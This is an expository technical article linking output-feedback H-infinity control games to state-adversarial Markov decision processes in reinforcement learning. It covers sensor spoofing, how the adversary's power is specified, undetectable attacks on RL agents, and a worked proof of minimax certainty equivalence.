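# Adversaries that corrupt observations: output-feedback H-infinity games and state-adversarial Markov decision processes

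## Acting on measurements that an opponent can falsify

Feedback control, used in thermostats and autopilots, steers a system by measuring it repeatedly and choosing each action based on the measurements. Inaccurate measurements can therefore lead to poor actions. Sensors drift, signals pick up noise, and people occasionally tamper with the measurements. An *observation adversary* is the extreme case, an opponent that changes what the controller observes but does not directly change the system's actual condition (its *true state*) or the rules by which that state evolves.

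Control theorists have studied how to act against such an opponent since the 1980s. They treat the problem as part of a game between a controller and a disturbance, and call it output-feedback H-infinity control. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, researchers formulated a similar problem in 2020 and named it the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The opponent need not be real in either case, because a designer who has prepared for the most damaging error of a given size has also prepared for ordinary errors of that size.

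### Pushes and false readings

Suppose a vehicle drives alongside a wall and uses GPS to stay two metres away from it. If a gust of wind pushes the vehicle toward the wall, the next reading shows that it is closer, and the steering can correct. But if there is no wind and the reading places the vehicle three metres from the wall when it is at two, the steering moves it a metre closer. If the reading is still a metre too high, the vehicle now appears to be at the correct distance when it is only one metre from the wall.

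*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same example, in which a car plans its route from GPS coordinates and may hit a wall because the coordinates are wrong. The paper covers sensor noise and measurement error as well as man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone intercepts a signal and alters it.

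The gust acts on the *dynamics*, the rule that carries one state into the next. The bad reading acts on the *observation*. Control theory puts both into one model, which Bernhard (1996), in *A Separation Theorem for Expected Value and Feared Value Discrete Time Control*, writes for discrete time steps as

$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = h_t(x_t, w_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state (for the vehicle, its position, heading and speed), $u_t$ is the control (the steering angle), and $y_t$ is the measurement. The disturbance $w_t$ stands for whatever the controller does not choose and the designer cannot predict. It appears in both equations. The part of it that enters $f_t$ is a push, and the part that enters $h_t$ is a false reading. The linear version in Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, makes the split easy to see:

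$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Dw, \qquad y = Cx + Ew.$$

The matrix $D$ determines how the disturbance moves the system, and $E$ determines how it corrupts the measurement. If $D = 0$, then after the start the disturbance can only falsify measurements.

A controller that sees the true state can use *state feedback*, a rule $u_t = \varphi_t(x_t)$. Otherwise it has to use *output feedback*, a rule that depends only on past measurements and controls. The vehicle with the doubtful GPS is limited to output feedback, even if its software treats the GPS reading as the state.

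### Planning for the worst case

Two common ways to handle an unpredictable disturbance are stochastic control, which assigns it a probability distribution and minimises the expected cost, and minimax control, which minimises the cost under the worst disturbance. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, trace the word "minimax" to the statistical decision theory of the 1950s. Control engineers already saw in the 1960s that game theory could help them design minimax controllers, but the theory of dynamic games was still at an early stage, especially in its treatment of what each player knows, and gave them no general method.

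The game in question is *zero-sum*: whatever one player gains, the other loses. A single number, the cost $J$, therefore describes the stakes for both. The controller picks a rule $\varphi$ to make $J$ small and the adversary picks a disturbance $w$ to make it large. A cautious designer computes

$$\inf_{\varphi}\ \sup_{w}\ J(\varphi, w),$$

the lowest cost that some rule can guarantee when the adversary replies to that rule as harmfully as it can.

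Taken literally, this can be absurdly pessimistic, since a large enough disturbance wrecks any vehicle. One remedy is to limit the disturbance. Another is to charge for it. In Bernhard's 1996 treatment the counterpart of an expected value is a "feared value",

$$\mathbb{F}_w\,\phi = \max_w\,[\phi(w) + \Gamma(w)],$$

where $\phi(w)$ is the cost that the disturbance causes and $\Gamma(w) \le 0$ is a penalty on using it. Suppose a drive costs 4 with a correct reading and 30 with a reading that is a metre off. If the bad reading has a probability of one percent, the expected cost is 4.26. The worst case without a penalty is 30. With a penalty of 20 on the bad reading, the feared value is the larger of 4 and 10, so 10. (The numbers are only for illustration.) Setting the penalty to zero for every permitted disturbance gives back the plain worst case.

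H-infinity control charges for the *energy* of the disturbance, meaning its squared size added up over time. Let $z$ be the quantity that the designer wants to keep small, say a mix of the vehicle's distance from its proper line and its steering effort. The H-infinity norm of the controlled linear system, starting from rest, is the largest ratio that any disturbance can produce:

$$\sup_{w \neq 0}\ \frac{\lVert z\rVert_2}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

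Each double-bar term is the square root of an energy, so a bound $\gamma$ on this ratio is a bound $\gamma^2$ on the ratio of energies. If $\gamma = 3$, the output carries at most nine times the energy of the disturbance. The number $\gamma$ is called the attenuation level. According to Bernhard's 2015 account, asking whether a controller can achieve a given $\gamma$ amounts to asking whether

$$\inf_{\varphi}\ \sup_{w}\int \left(\lVert z(t)\rVert^2 - \gamma^2 \lVert w(t)\rVert^2\right)dt \ \le\ 0.$$

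One can read this as a game in which the adversary tries to maximize the output energy minus $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy. The guarantee holds when the controller can keep this difference from exceeding zero. The theory included false readings from the start. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover and Khargonekar, 1989) counts sensor noise among the external inputs in $w$, together with disturbances and commands.

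### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for much of this. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. The *value* of a state under a policy is the reward that an agent can expect from there on,

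$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \beta^k\, r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right],$$

with $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it comes. At $\beta = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. (The papers write $\gamma$ for the discount factor, which would collide with the attenuation level.) The sign is also the other way round from control theory: the agent maximises reward where the controller minimises cost.

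"Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. An agent that sees the current state therefore gains nothing by remembering how it got there, so an ordinary policy takes only the state as input.

In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent receives an observation $o$ instead of the state $s$. The observation occurs with a fixed probability $p(o \mid s)$, and the best policy typically depends on the whole history of observations and actions.

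### Why a false reading is harder to handle

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known adversary in reinforcement learning before 2020, a second network trained to apply forces to a simulated robot, for instance to the foot of a one-legged hopper. The adversary's reward was the robot's loss, and both players observed the true state. An observation adversary, by contrast, changes where the robot appears to be without moving it.

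(Pushing adversaries bring troubles of their own. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* already warns that very strong forces make learning unstable, and *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary can learn faster than the agent and so produce overly aggressive disturbances. Later researchers answered with constraints from robust control, among them bounds on the same output-to-disturbance ratio, at the price of extra tuning.)

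To see what the difference does to the agent, freeze the adversary, so that it follows one known rule $\nu$. Suppose first that it pushes, choosing force $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(b \mid s)$. The agent then faces the transition probabilities

$$p_\nu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

If a fixed adversary changes only the transitions, the agent still faces an ordinary MDP, and a policy that depends only on the current state is sufficient. If the adversary instead falsifies observations, it leaves the transitions unchanged but shows the agent $\hat s$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(\hat s \mid s)$, which serves as the observation probability in a POMDP. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the clearest difference between its setting and that of Pinto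 and colleagues.

An adversary that adapts is harder to handle than a fixed one because it can tailor its false observations to the agent's policy, leaving the designer no fixed $p(o \mid s)$ to write down. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2020 that a POMDP cannot express the worst case.

The agent therefore does not know its true state, so it helps to remember earlier readings. In the vehicle example, suppose each reading can be wrong by at most one metre. The first reading is 5 metres from the wall, which puts the vehicle between 4 and 6 metres away. The vehicle then moves 2 metres farther out, so it must be between 6 and 8. The second reading is 8.5, which alone would allow any position from 7.5 to 9.5. Only positions between 7.5 and 8 fit both readings, so remembering the first reduces the uncertainty from two metres to half a metre.

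This worked only because the vehicle recorded its own steering. Without knowing that it had moved 2 metres, it could not have related the first reading to the second. Past actions are therefore evidence here, which they never are for an agent that sees the true state. Pushes and false readings also compound each other. If wind may shift the vehicle by up to half a metre between readings, the range that fits both readings grows to between 7.5 and 8.5.

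Remembering past readings does not always narrow the range of possible positions, however. Suppose the adversary makes every reading exactly one metre too high. The vehicle is at 4 and the sensor reads 5; the vehicle moves to 6 and the sensor reads 7. The second reading allows positions from 6 to 8, the same range that the first reading and the steering had already implied. The adversary can continue this indefinitely, and the range will never become narrower than two metres. The controller must therefore choose an action that is tolerable at every position in the range. For a vehicle beside a wall, the end of the range nearest the wall matters much more than the middle.

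Estimation in such a game therefore serves the control objective, whereas estimation usually aims to come as close to the truth as possible. James and Baras (1995), in *Robust H∞ Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Systems*, stress that the quantity their controller tracks need not be an accurate estimate of the state for this reason. That quantity is a function that assigns a number to every state the system might be in, so it is much larger than a single state estimate. They judged the state-feedback problem for nonlinear systems "reasonably well understood" at the time but found no general framework for output feedback.

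### How the two lines of work developed

In control theory, Whittle's *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981) replaced the expected cost with a criterion that includes a measure of risk-aversion. Whittle showed that the controller can still work from a state estimate, using a version of the Kalman filter (the standard recursive estimator for noisy measurements). In 1989 Doyle and colleagues published simple formulas for all the controllers that use only measurements and keep the H-infinity norm of a linear system below a chosen $\gamma$. They also remarked that the control and the external input can be viewed as strategies of opposing players.

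*H∞-optimal control and related minimax design problems* (Başar and Bernhard, 1991) takes the game as its starting point. Bernhard's minimax certainty-equivalence principle, from 1990 and 1991, lets a controller act, under certain conditions, as if the worst state consistent with the data were the true one. James and Baras describe this approach as following Whittle's, and they also connect their own information state, the function mentioned above, to Whittle's work.

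In deep learning, this work began with image classifiers that change their answer when someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. In 2017 three groups (Huang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Kos and Song) showed that such noise can also mislead neural-network policies. Zhang and colleagues described these in 2021 as the first such demonstrations. Many of the early attacks altered the screen images of Atari games. This changes only what the agent observes, because repainting a few pixels does not move the ball inside the game. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, a standard agent won at Pong by 21 points, the largest possible margin, but lost by 21 once an attacker could shift each pixel by 1/255 of its range.

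That 2020 paper also introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), an MDP in which an adversary replaces the state that the agent observes with another from a permitted set. Its subject overlaps heavily with three decades of earlier work in control theory, but the paper does not build on that work. None of its 90 references is a work on H-infinity games. It does cite the paper by Pinto and colleagues, who drew on H-infinity control and cited Başar and Bernhard, but their adversary applies forces to the agent rather than changing what it observes.

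## Specifying what the adversary may do

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The ship-tracking company Pole Star Global blamed fake GPS signals that gave the crew a wrong position (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). The operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology later looked for such interference in the positions that ships broadcast. Their paper, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), attributes the grounding to Red Sea spoofing and shows that the spoofing had begun months earlier. *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a notice from RNTF, which campaigns for backups to GPS, puts the totals at 31 areas of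 persistent abnormal GPS activity, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

If the analysts are right, the spoofer was an observation adversary, because it falsified the ship's position reading while the shoals stayed in place and the ship presumably still answered its rudder. Anyone designing an autopilot to withstand such an adversary must first specify how far the false position may lie from the true one, what the spoofer knows, and which instruments it can corrupt. No algorithm supplies these assumptions, and any guarantee computed later holds only against adversaries that satisfy them.

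### A price on energy or a limit at every step

H-infinity control charges for the energy of a disturbance but puts no ceiling on it. In an SA-MDP, the adversary may show the agent any state in the perturbation set $B(s)$ free of charge, and nothing outside it. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues the set is a ball,

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \max_i |\hat s_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon\},$$

so every coordinate may be off by up to $\varepsilon$ at every step. For Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, $\varepsilon$ was 0.075 on a normalised scale.

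Suppose an adversary adds 0.075 to one coordinate for 1,000 steps. The energy of this bias is $1000 \times 0.075^2 \approx 5.6$. With the same energy, an adversary could instead shift a single reading by $\sqrt{5.6} \approx 2.4$, about 32 times the limit per step. The ball, however, lets the adversary bias all eleven of Hopper's coordinates by 0.075 at once, which takes an energy of about 62 over 1,000 steps.

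A controller with attenuation level $\gamma = 3$ that starts from rest guarantees an output energy of at most $9 \times 5.6 \approx 51$ for both the steady bias and the single jump. The bound rises by about 0.05 with each further step of the bias. An energy penalty therefore suits faults that are brief, even if they are large. It also leads to solvable equations, the Riccati conditions given in the section on the linear controller. A per-step limit is more natural for a sensor with a known maximum error, or for an attacker who keeps every change small to avoid detection.

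Neither the H-infinity bound nor a fixed distance limit helps much with the crudest spoofing. Inside GNSS mentions ships in the region whose positions jumped by as much as 6,300 kilometres. Such a jump has so much energy that the H-infinity bound would permit almost any damage, while a limit of a hundred metres would exclude the jump altogether. The sensible response is to recognise the reading as impossible and discard it.

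A designer can also combine the two conventions. In Bernhard's feared value, $\Gamma$ may penalize the square of the error up to some limit and be minus infinity beyond it, which rules out larger errors.

### What the adversary knows

Zhang and colleagues model the adversary as a fixed function $\nu(s)$ of the current true state, which the agent cannot see. The strongest attacks in their experiments also use the agent's own network. They defend the assumption by pointing to published attacks, many of which compute each perturbation from the current input and a network with fixed parameters. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the attacker more: access to a clean copy of the environment, the victim's policy, every defence the victim runs, and the true state in real time. The adversary in the H-infinity game is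 just as well informed. It chooses its disturbances knowing the control rule, and can work out the entire run in advance if that rule is deterministic.

The reason for assuming a well-informed adversary is that a policy that holds up against one also holds up against an ignorant adversary with the same permitted set. But the assumption is pessimistic. The Georgia Tech researchers recognise regional spoofing because it displaces many ships at once, in physically implausible ways that correlate across vessels. Such a spoofer can hardly be tailoring each false position to one ship's autopilot.

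The SA-MDP's memoryless adversary is enough against an agent that reacts only to its current observation. An agent with memory can compare each observation with the previous one, so the adversary may also need memory, if only to keep its false observations consistent.

One can also couple the perturbations over time, for instance by bounding how fast they may change. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off, mostly for adversaries that alter the dynamics. An adversary that chooses a new perturbation at every step can drive the agent into situations from which it cannot recover. One that chooses once per episode usually leaves the task solvable, but may miss weaknesses that only a well-timed attack exposes. A bound on the rate of change falls between the two. How much coupling matters in practice probably depends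 on the defence. When Sun and colleagues attacked an agent that uses recent history to clean up its observations, its reward was 29.0 under a standard attack and 28.5 under the time-coupled version, a difference well within the spread between runs.

### Attacks that are hard to detect

If the agent can raise an alarm, the adversary has a reason to hold back that has nothing to do with energy or distance. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turn this into a constraint. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of everything the agent observes and does in an ordinary run, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under attack. The adversary minimises the agent's return subject to

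$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \delta.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left measures how readily data can tell the two distributions apart. At zero they are identical, and no statistical test does better than guessing. (The paper writes $\epsilon$ for the threshold $\delta$.)

Their smallest example lasts one step. The world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that fits the state. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. An unconstrained adversary always reports the wrong state, which reduces the return to 0. But the agent then observes state 1 two thirds of the time, so it can detect the attack after enough repetitions. An undetectable adversary always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2. The agent then observes state 2 with probability $1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3$, as it would without an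 attack, and earns 1/6 rather than 0. (The returns fit a reward of 2 for a correct action in state 1, 1/2 for one in state 2, and nothing for a mistake.) Staying undetectable requires randomness here, since any deterministic rule that lies would change the observed frequencies.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues use symmetries to construct perfectly undetectable attacks. The adversary picks a false starting state and simulates the ordinary dynamics from there, using the agent's real actions. The vehicle beside the wall, with every reading a metre too high, is an example. Its readings match a possible drive that started one metre farther out. If starting points one metre apart are equally common, the agent cannot detect the bias from any record of readings and steering.

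Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained approximate illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks, against agents with an anomaly detector set to raise a false alarm in 3 percent of cases. The detector caught conventional attacks almost every time and illusory ones rarely. Conventional attacks did more damage than illusory ones before the researchers accounted for detection, and almost none afterwards. This adjustment assumes that an alarm saves the agent completely, but an agent that knows its observations are false may still lack the correct ones. The agents could not observe their rewards during operation, which might otherwise have warned them. In a separate test, ten people watched videos of two of the tasks and called the illusory attacks suspicious about as often as normal runs. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference.

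Detection matters most when perturbations are large. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the observations, improved performance under attack by an average of 61 percent with a budget of 0.05, but by only 15 percent with a budget of 0.2.

### Which sensors the adversary can reach

The ball lets the adversary corrupt the observation of every state coordinate. Real attackers can often corrupt only some of them. For example, a fake GPS signal does not affect a ship's magnetic compass. In an SA-MDP, the designer can model this directly by allowing no error in the coordinates that come from a trusted sensor.

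The standard H-infinity formulas do not permit that. In the measurement equation $y = Cx + Ew$, they require the matrix $EE^\top$ to be invertible, which means that every measurement, and every combination of measurements, must carry some disturbance. The reason is the way the controller judges a possible state $x$. If the true state were $x$, the adversary would have needed at least the energy

$$(y - Cx)^\top (EE^\top)^{-1} (y - Cx)$$

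to produce the reading $y$. For a perfect sensor no amount of energy explains a mismatch, the inverse does not exist, and the formulas would have to give that sensor infinite weight.

Designers usually represent a trusted sensor by giving it a small disturbance coefficient. Suppose GPS and an odometer both measure position, with independent disturbances that enter through coefficients of 1 and 0.1. The adversary then needs 1 unit of energy to create a one-metre error in the GPS reading and 100 units to create the same error in the odometer reading. If the designer makes the odometer's coefficient too small, the controller will react too strongly to the odometer's ordinary errors.

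A stealthy attack may fail if the adversary cannot corrupt even one of the sensors. Sun and colleagues note that an attack built on an imaginary but self-consistent history fails if the agent gets a single timely look at the true state.

### Why a uniform ball describes few real threats

The ball is convenient because one number specifies it. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, object that equal errors in different coordinates have very different effects. They took a Hopper agent with an average reward of 3,548 and added a constant to one coordinate at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle did no harm (3,584), while the same error in the torso's angular velocity reduced the reward to 415. Sensitivity also varies with the state, since a robot that is about to fall can tolerate less error than a stable one. Normalising the coordinates does not solve the problem, because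 it scales each coordinate by how much it usually varies, which may be quite different from how large the sensor's error can be.

They replace $\varepsilon$ with a separate half-width $r_i(s)$ for each coordinate and state, and look for the largest set that keeps the agent's loss within a tolerance $\Delta$:

$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_\nu\,[J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)] \le \Delta.$$

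Here $J(\pi)$ is the discounted return of the policy, and $J(\pi_\nu)$ is its return when it acts on false observations from the set. The constraint is intractable, partly because an attack changes which states the agent visits. Chen and colleagues instead use the states from unattacked runs, penalise perturbations that greatly change the agent's behaviour, and approximate the rest with a quadratic. The resulting formula gives a coordinate a narrow range if small errors in it would substantially reduce the return.

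They tested four kinds of agent on three simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the largest loss of discounted return under any of four attacks was:

| How the agent learned | Return without attack | Loss, ball with ε = 0.05 | Loss, ball with ε = 0.20 | Loss, shaped set with Δ = 20 | Loss, shaped set with Δ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 421.5 | 84.8 | 399.2 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
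| PPO with the 2020 defence of Zhang and colleagues | 349.4 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| PPO against a learned adversary | 345.7 | 32.6 | 259.1 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| PPO with an estimate of worst-case reward | 331.4 | 6.6 | 44.4 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

A ball with $\varepsilon = 0.20$ nearly destroyed one agent's performance but barely affected another's. With the shaped sets, the losses stayed close to the tolerance $\Delta$ or below it. Over all robots, agents and tolerances, the loss stayed within $\Delta$ in 37 of 48 tests. The worst failures came at $\Delta = 40$, where three losses exceeded 100.

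These sets help identify where a policy is fragile. They seem backwards as a description of a threat, because a more fragile policy gets a smaller set, whereas the strength of a spoofer's transmitter does not depend on how good the autopilot is. Chen and colleagues use them only to evaluate finished policies.

For agents that see images, a different problem with the ball is that perturbations inside it can leave an image's meaning almost unchanged. In a simulated street scene shown by Sun and colleagues, every pixel may change by up to 15/255 of its range, which makes the picture visibly noisy but leaves the pedestrians on the crossing. Sun and colleagues argue that this is the main reason recent defences look strong.

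The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The model learns from ordinary runs to generate a plausible next frame from the last four. During the attack, the adversary steers each denoising step towards frames that would make the agent choose an action that is bad in the true state, and a second network pulls the result back towards realistic images. One version generates each frame from the true history and might, for example, remove a pedestrian. The other uses the false frames the agent has already seen, so a car may appear to have passed a crossing that is still ahead.

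In the Atari game Freeway, where the agent scores by crossing a busy road, an undefended agent earned 34.1 without an attack. The agent with the history-based defence earned 29.0 under a conventional attack of size 15/255, 21.8 when SHIFT worked from the true history, and 10.6 when SHIFT continued the false one. Working from the true history has the weakness of breaking continuity between frames, for example when a pedestrian vanishes, while continuing the false history leads to observations that stray far from the real situation.

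The SA-MDP still applies despite this objection, since $B(s)$ can be any set of states, but a guarantee becomes harder to obtain. Nobody can list all the images that a diffusion model might produce, and if the set contains every plausible street scene, the agent can learn nothing about the pedestrian from the camera, so no policy can drive well using the camera alone.

Schott and colleagues approach the ball from the side of training. An agent that must cross a narrow bridge cannot learn to do so if the adversary blinds it there, yet on open ground the same perturbation may be too mild to teach it anything. They therefore restrict the adversary by what remains achievable. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best return available after action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack, $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ the best available under the worst attack in the original set, and $Q_\xi(s,a)$ the best available under a particular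 attack $\xi$. The attack preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if

$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ge Q_{\min}(s,a) + \alpha\,[Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s,a)].$$

If the two extremes are 100 and 20, then $\alpha = 0.6$ means that an agent adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 68. These best returns are unknown in practice, so a neural network estimates them for a slowly updated copy of the agent. The adversary then bases its attack on the largest of 40 candidate strengths that passes the test. Some perturbations still exceed this strength, because the method draws the actual strength at random to keep the estimates accurate.

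Schott and colleagues tried this on HalfCheetah, fine-tuning an existing agent for 30 million steps and then testing it against perturbations of different sizes. The best setting was $\alpha = 0.6$. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader robustness, but the reward-preserving agent did better than the random-strength agents both with and without an attack. The evidence comes from one simulated robot with three training runs per setting, and in some further tests specialised agents did slightly better at particular strengths. The restriction makes sense as a way of choosing training material, but it doesn't describe an attacker, who would have every reason to strike on the bridge.

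## Controlling for the worst state consistent with the data

Once the designer has specified the threat, the controller must still choose an action from readings that may be false. One shortcut is to act as though a single estimate of the state were true. Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence* when it does not worsen performance. In the classical case, a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the best action is found by applying the best state-feedback rule to the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) starts from this interpretation of the classical result.

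An estimate that is good on average offers little protection against an opponent who chooses the errors. Bernhard's minimax certainty-equivalence principle instead selects the possible state with the largest sum of what the adversary can have gained in reaching it and the damage still to come from there. The controller then acts as it would if it had observed that state.

### The cost ahead and the cost behind

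The 1996 version by Bernhard uses the discrete-time model introduced earlier, in which the disturbance $w_t$ enters both the dynamics $f_t$ and the measurement $h_t$. Time runs in steps from 0 to $T$. The control $u_t$ may depend on earlier readings and controls, but $y_t$ itself arrives too late to influence it. The cost $M(x_T)$ depends only on the final state. This is less restrictive than it looks, because a running cost such as fuel can be an extra state variable that adds up the fuel burnt so far. The adversary chooses the starting state as well as the disturbances, and pays for both through penalties $Q_0(x_0) \le 0$ and $\Gamma_t(w_t) \le 0$. The controller tries to minimise

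$$\max_{x_0,\,w}\ \Big[M(x_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t(w_t) + Q_0(x_0)\Big].$$

Suppose for a moment that the controller can see the state. Its worst-case future cost from state $x$ is the full-information value $V_t(x)$, which follows from a backward recursion due to Rufus Isaacs, a founder of the theory of differential games:

$$V_T(x) = M(x), \qquad V_t(x) = \min_u \max_w\,[V_{t+1}(f_t(x,u,w)) + \Gamma_t(w)].$$

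The minimising $u$ is the full-information control, written $\varphi_t(x)$ here.

The other half of the calculation runs forward. The cost-to-come $W_t(x)$ is the most net payoff that the adversary can have collected on the way to $x$, given the readings so far. With a cost on the final state only, nothing has been collected yet, so $W_t(x)$ is just the smallest bill the adversary can have run up, with a minus sign. It starts at $W_0 = Q_0$. After control $u_t$ and reading $y_t$ it becomes

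$$W_{t+1}(x) = \max_{\xi,\,w}\,\{W_t(\xi) + \Gamma_t(w)\ :\ f_t(\xi,u_t,w) = x,\ \ h_t(\xi,w) = y_t\}.$$

To judge a state $x$, the controller considers every earlier state $\xi$ and disturbance $w$ that would have led to $x$ and produced the reading the controller received. It keeps the combination most favorable to the adversary. If no such combination exists, $W_{t+1}(x) = -\infty$ and the controller can rule $x$ out.

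Take the vehicle beside the wall again. The sensor reads 5 metres, the vehicle moves 2 metres out, the sensor reads 8.5, and the vehicle then stands still for a step. There is no wind and no prior knowledge of the position. This time a reading may be wrong by any amount, but an error of $e$ metres costs the adversary $e^2$. The first reading and the move give a cost-to-come of $-(x-7)^2$. The second reading adds $-(x-8.5)^2$, and the sum is

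$$-(x-7)^2 - (x-8.5)^2 = -2(x-7.75)^2 - 1.125.$$

The cheapest explanation puts the vehicle at 7.75 metres. Even this one costs the adversary 1.125, since no position fits both readings exactly.

The principle combines the two functions:

$$\hat x_t \in \arg\max_x\,[V_t(x) + W_t(x)], \qquad u_t = \varphi_t(\hat x_t).$$

Suppose in this region every metre closer to the wall adds 4 to the future cost, so that $V_t(x)$ is a constant minus $4x$. The sum is then largest at $x = 6.75$, and the controller steers as if the vehicle were a metre closer to the wall than the explanation with the smallest penalty suggests. If the penalty on false readings is four times as large, the worst state is 7.5; the higher this penalty, the closer the controller stays to its readings. According to *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (James, Baras and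 Elliott, 1994), Whittle called the two functions "past stress" and "future stress".

### When acting on one state is optimal

We have not yet shown that the recipe works well. It might not, because $\varphi_t(\hat x_t)$ is the best reply to the state $\hat x_t$, and the adversary may have brought about a different state.

To state Bernhard's condition, first subtract from the cost-to-come its own maximum: $Q_t(x) = W_t(x) - \max_\xi W_t(\xi)$. This removes what the adversary has paid in any case (the 1.125 above), which no present decision can alter. Then let

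$$S_t(x,u) = \max_w\,[V_{t+1}(f_t(x,u,w)) + \Gamma_t(w)] + Q_t(x).$$

This is the worst net outcome if the true state is $x$ and the controller plays $u$. Minimising it over $u$ for a given $x$ gives $V_t(x) + Q_t(x)$. So $\max_x \min_u S_t$ is the outcome when the controller learns $x$ before it chooses, and $\min_u \max_x S_t$ is the outcome when it has to choose without knowing. Ignorance never helps, so the latter is at least as large. Bernhard requires the gap between them to be a constant known in advance. That is, there must be numbers $R_t$, with $R_T = 0$, such that

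$$\max_x \min_u S_t(x,u) + R_t \;=\; \min_u \max_x S_t(x,u) + R_{t+1}$$

at every step and for every history that can arise. If so, the control that minimises $\max_x S_t(x,u)$ is optimal.

The proof is an induction backwards in time. Let $U_t(Q)$ be the lowest cost that the controller can guarantee from time $t$ on, when its normalised cost-to-come is $Q$. The claim is that

$$U_t(Q) = \max_x\,[V_t(x) + Q(x)] + R_t.$$

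At time $T$ no decisions remain, the guaranteed cost is $\max_x[M(x)+Q(x)]$, and the claim holds because $V_T = M$. Now suppose that it holds at $t+1$. Once the controller has chosen $u$, it faces the most harmful reading, net of what that reading costs the adversary, and then the worst state that fits the reading. But every pair $(x,w)$ produces exactly one reading. Maximising over readings, and then over the pairs that fit each reading, is therefore the same as maximising over all pairs at once:

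$$U_t(Q) = \min_u \max_{x,\,w}\,[V_{t+1}(f_t(x,u,w)) + \Gamma_t(w) + Q(x)] + R_{t+1} = \min_u \max_x S_t(x,u) + R_{t+1}.$$

By the condition, this equals $\max_x \min_u S_t + R_t$, which is $\max_x[V_t(x)+Q(x)] + R_t$. That is the claim at time $t$.

The theorem as it stands recommends minimising $\max_x S_t$, which is not yet the same as acting on $\hat x_t$. The two coincide if the gap is zero and only one control is best at $\hat x_t$. (The proviso matters. Let $S = xu$ with both numbers between $-1$ and 1. Both orders give 0 and the worst state is $x = 0$, where every control costs nothing, yet only $u = 0$ guarantees a cost of 0.)

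By the classical minimax theorem, the gap is zero, under mild technical conditions, when $S_t$ is convex in $u$ and concave in $x$. Linear systems with quadratic costs can satisfy this. In these systems, the future cost is convex in $x$ and the cost-to-come is concave, so their sum is concave in $x$ if disturbances are penalized heavily enough.

One step is enough to see how "expensive enough" comes in. Let

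$$S(x,u) = (u-x)^2 - c\,(x-m)^2,$$

so the controller wants to match the state, its estimate is $m$, and the adversary pays $c$ times the squared distance between the truth and the estimate. A controller that sees $x$ plays $u = x$, and the adversary can then do no better than $x = m$, for a value of 0. Suppose that $c$ is above 1. If the controller has to move first, the adversary's best reply to $u$ yields $\frac{c}{c-1}(u-m)^2$, which is smallest at $u = m$, where it is also 0. Both orders agree and $u = m$ is optimal. At $c = 2$, a controller that misses $m$ by one unit risks a cost of 2.

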